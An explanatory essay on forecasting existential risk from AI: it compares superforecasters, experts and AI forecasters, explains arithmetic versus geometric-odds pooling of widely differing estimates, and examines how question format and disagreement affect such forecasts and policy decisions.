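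In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on AI forecasting because they gave the earliest date for an AI win on ForecastBench. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the institute's summary left out a passage from the full report about how little some forecasters thought a win would mean. Superforecasters had pointed out that many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data helps, and that the institute tests so many systems that one would eventually win by luck. The objection is fair, because a person can expect AI to pass a test soon and still think it is a poor test.

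In July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, but gave their 2024 answers working largely alone, with little chance to update. It also suggests that AI may be copying market prices. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no ForecastBench entrant, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten the market price it received, so this evidence doesn't favour humans over the best AI systems.

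Copying other people's forecasts would matter more for questions about catastrophe. There is no reliable market price for human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings. An AI that copied forecasts would also have to choose between the experts and superforecasters whose dispute it was supposed to settle.

Success on ordinary questions may also not extend to harder kinds. The 297 questions in Metaculus's spring contest all concerned events between January and May 2026. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. In November, experts thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions, and a new test was a few months away. Some of the most important questions about AI risk are conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe is if companies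 automate AI research.

AI systems, like humans, have also underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, a few months before the Riemann proof, AI systems and the top human forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

There is almost no evidence for long-run questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI system about an effort to make colds half as common by 2040. The system produced a forecast in five minutes, for $8, and cited 212 sources. Since the answer won't be known for 14 years, Alexander began by comparing the forecast with another forecaster's. Reciprocal scoring also uses agreement between forecasters as a substitute for the truth, and both methods can mislead if the forecasters share a mistake.

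The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to avoid part of this problem with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and replay it many times to see how often each result follows and what the change caused. This could show whether a system that answers ordinary questions well is also good at conditional and causal ones. It can't show whether the same system would be accurate about a real catastrophe that has never happened, but it would test one assumption behind both arguments from track records.

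## Combining forecasts that differ a hundredfold

A government deciding whether to slow AI development can't wait until 2100 to learn who was right, and track records give it no decisive reason to prefer one group. It could combine their forecasts. This worked well on the XPT's short-run questions, where the Forecasting Research Institute found the median forecast much more accurate than the typical participant's. But at the end of the 2023 debate, the concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When forecasts are this far apart, the combined forecast depends heavily on how they are averaged.

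### Two averages

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average:

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10.1%

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and 0.12% becomes 0.0012/0.9988 ≈ 0.0012. To average two odds geometrically, multiply them and take the square root:

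√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

Turning this back into a probability gives

0.0173 / 1.0173 ≈ 1.7%

The arithmetic mean is the same number of percentage points from both forecasts. The geometric mean of the odds, 0.0173, differs from each group's odds by the same factor, being about 14 times the sceptics' odds and a fourteenth of the concerned group's.

A government that trusts one group more can count that group's forecast three times and the other's once. To find the geometric mean, it would multiply the four odds together and take the fourth root.

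| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group counts three times | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| Equal | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Sceptics count three times | 5.1% | 0.45% |

With equal weights, switching methods changes the answer sixfold, which is more than tripling either group's weight does under either method.

### When to use each average

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one group is roughly right and the other has nothing useful to add, but can't tell which is which. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it on these grounds and shows that geometric averages can contradict each other. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric method gives every event 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%, while the arithmetic mean gives each event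 one-third.

One reader of the essay replied with a case where the arithmetic mean fails badly. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and the tenth person says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain. A single high forecast can dominate the arithmetic mean, so the mean is only as credible as that forecast.

The geometric mean works better when people with more extreme forecasts tend to know more. Another reader simulated forecasters who all followed the same news but stopped following it at different times. Those who had followed it longest usually had the most extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean beat the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean also did slightly better on about 850 real questions from Metaculus, with a Brier score of 0.116 against 0.122 (lower is better). Giving recent forecasts more weight helped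 about twice as much as switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean. But few of those questions resembled a dispute between 20% and 0.12%.

In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg explain why the geometric method can be good at combining evidence. In their example, someone tosses a coin twice. Ann sees only the first toss, which lands heads, and Ben sees only the second, which lands tails. The arithmetic mean of their forecasts still gives a two-thirds chance that both tosses landed the same way. The geometric method gives zero probability to any outcome that either person has ruled out, which leaves only the correct result, heads and then tails.

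However, if Ann and Ben began with different views about the coin, the geometric mean averages those views as well as the evidence. Ann might want to use Ben's evidence without averaging in his starting view. In the 2023 debate, the two groups had already spent eight weeks sharing their evidence, and much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting assumptions, so the geometric mean's main advantage is weak here. The arithmetic mean is the better choice for a government that gives each group an even chance of being right.

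Sometimes neither average is right. If two people both start at 50% and independent evidence moves each of them to 25%, each has found evidence of three to one against. Together, that evidence justifies odds of nine to one against, or 10%, while both averages give 25%.

### The spread of individual answers

Individual forecasts differed much more than the group medians did. Among superforecasters in the XPT, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding zeros. Nearly all the AI experts' estimates were between one in a thousand and near certainty.

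Among all participants who gave an answer above zero, the median was about 1%. One in 20 gave less than about 0.0001%, and one in 20 gave more than about 37%. Converting each forecast to a constant annual risk gives a median of 0.013%, an arithmetic mean of 0.12% and a geometric mean of the odds of 0.0055%. The arithmetic mean is more than 20 times the geometric mean.

The superforecasters' median of 0.38% would be the same if the lowest answer were 0.1% instead of one in 100 billion. The arithmetic mean would also barely change, but it is very sensitive to high answers. Among 88 people, a single answer of 90% adds about one percentage point to the mean, more than twice the superforecasters' median.

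The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because a single answer of zero makes it zero, whatever the other answers are. Seven of the 163 people who answered said exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. The figures above leave these seven out because they probably meant that the risk was too small to bother with. Letting them set the result would make sense if they had seen proof that extinction was impossible, as Ann had seen that the first toss was not tails.

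### Why small probabilities are hard to state

Forecasters can't easily learn from experience whether to say 0.1% or 0.01%. Suppose someone gives each of 1,000 unrelated events a 0.1% chance, and none happens. If 0.1% was right, there was a 37% chance that none would happen. If 0.01% was right, there was a 90% chance. A thousand results therefore favour the lower figure by only about 2.5 to one.

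A very low estimate can also be far too low if there is even a small chance that the argument behind it is wrong. For example, an argument might put the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk would then be 10%, the overall risk is about 0.1%, a million times higher.

Data on smaller disasters may not help much. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes an analysis in which the exponent of the fitted curve varied from 1.5 to 3 over the period studied. Extending the curve to an event 1,000 times as large would give estimates that differ about 30,000-fold between those two exponents.

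This uncertainty barely affects the arithmetic mean but can change the geometric mean severalfold. If the sceptics had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.5%. The geometric mean therefore depends on distinctions between very small probabilities, which forecasters have almost no practice in making.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

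The wording of a question can change people's answers far more than any method of averaging. After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to give the risk as "1 in X" after showing them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

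| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The second set of answers is not necessarily better. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that when the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. High percentages can be just as vague. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the risk of extinction at about 15%.

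The Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the results don't show which mattered more. In the institute's discussion of the XPT, one commenter proposed separating the two effects by giving some people the unlikely examples as percentages and others more ordinary examples as "1 in X".

The format probably has some effect by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20", so someone who wants to express the same level of worry in both formats might give a lower probability in the second. But nothing suggests this could account for a 600,000-fold difference.

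For probabilities below 1%, the same guide recommends frequencies but advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. With a common denominator, the sceptics' risk estimate is 12 in 10,000 and the concerned group's is 2,000 in 10,000.

No one knows how much asking for percentages affected the forecasts of experts and superforecasters. If it made both groups' forecasts ten times too high, the corrected arithmetic mean would be 1% instead of 10.1%, and the corrected geometric mean would be about 0.16%. Averaging wouldn't remove this error, because both groups would share it. By September 2024, Karger's colleagues had begun testing formats on risks with known answers, such as death by lightning. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers.

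### Whether people who disagree should move closer

Averaging treats disagreement as a reason for people to change their estimates. Philosophers dispute this even when two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends working out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that it is $43, and the other is just as confident that it is $45. Both are usually right, and equally often, and neither has an independent reason to think the other made the mistake. Christensen concludes that each should become about as confident in the friend's answer as in their own.

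Thomas Kelly had argued against this in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). If one person judges the evidence correctly and the other misjudges it, they learn from comparing notes that one careful person accepts the claim and another rejects it. Those two facts cancel out, leaving the original evidence. Because that evidence still supports the person who judged it correctly, that person has no reason to change their view.

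Kelly's argument does little to help a government that can't tell who judged the evidence correctly. Christensen's fits the government's position better, but his restaurant example is an imperfect comparison. The friends know how often each has been right about bills, while nobody has a record of being right about extinction. A friend who said $450, more than the whole bill, would deserve much less weight. Each side in the AI dispute finds the other's figure almost that hard to believe, but has no known total to check it against. Even if both sides agreed to meet halfway, they would still have to decide whether halfway was 10.1% or 1.7%.

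In the XPT, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, even though the superforecasters moved slightly further from the experts' original view. Karger isn't sure whether argument or news caused the changes.

### Decisions at 1% and 10%

Many decisions would be the same whether the risk was 1% or 10%. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone alive, roughly eight billion people, and a $10 billion safety programme would remove one-hundredth of the risk. At a risk of 1%, the programme would save 800,000 lives on average, for $12,500 each. At 10%, it would save eight million, for $1,250 each. Rich countries often spend far more than either amount to prevent a death. Even at the sceptics' 0.12%, the cost would be only about $104,000 per life.

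This supports Karger's suggestion that people whose risk estimates differ tenfold may still agree on policies such as making AI companies liable for harm. The groups' similar forecasts of severe harm over the next thousand years also support it. Rodriguez thought those forecasts implied many of the same precautions, though with less urgency for the sceptics.

Whether to take measures with larger downsides can depend on the estimate. Suppose a pause in AI development would cut the risk by a tenth, but would delay medical advances that would have saved 40 million people. At a risk of 1%, the pause would save eight million lives on average, far fewer than would be lost to the delay. At 10%, it would save 80 million. The pause becomes worthwhile at a risk of 5%, so it is justified if the forecasts are combined using the arithmetic mean but not the geometric mean. Someone who also counted the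 lives of future generations would accept a pause at a much lower risk.

The pause would save 160 million lives on average if the concerned group's forecast is right, and about one million if the sceptics' is. If each group is equally likely to be right, the expected number is about 80 million, the same as the arithmetic mean of the forecasts gives. That is a strong reason to use the arithmetic mean for a decision like this.

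The AI forecast can also change which cause a foundation should fund. If a grant would reduce the risk from either AI or pandemics by the same fraction, and the foundation puts the pandemic risk at 3%, it should fund pandemic work if the AI risk is 1% and AI work if the AI risk is 10%.

Finding out which group is right would also be valuable. In the pause example, a government that acts now on the arithmetic mean saves about 40 million lives on average, after subtracting the harm from the delay. If it could first learn which estimate was right, it would pause only if the concerned group was right, and the average gain would be 60 million. The extra 20 million would justify a great deal of research, but research would probably achieve only a small part of it, because learning the answer to the best question from the 2023 debate would close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups.
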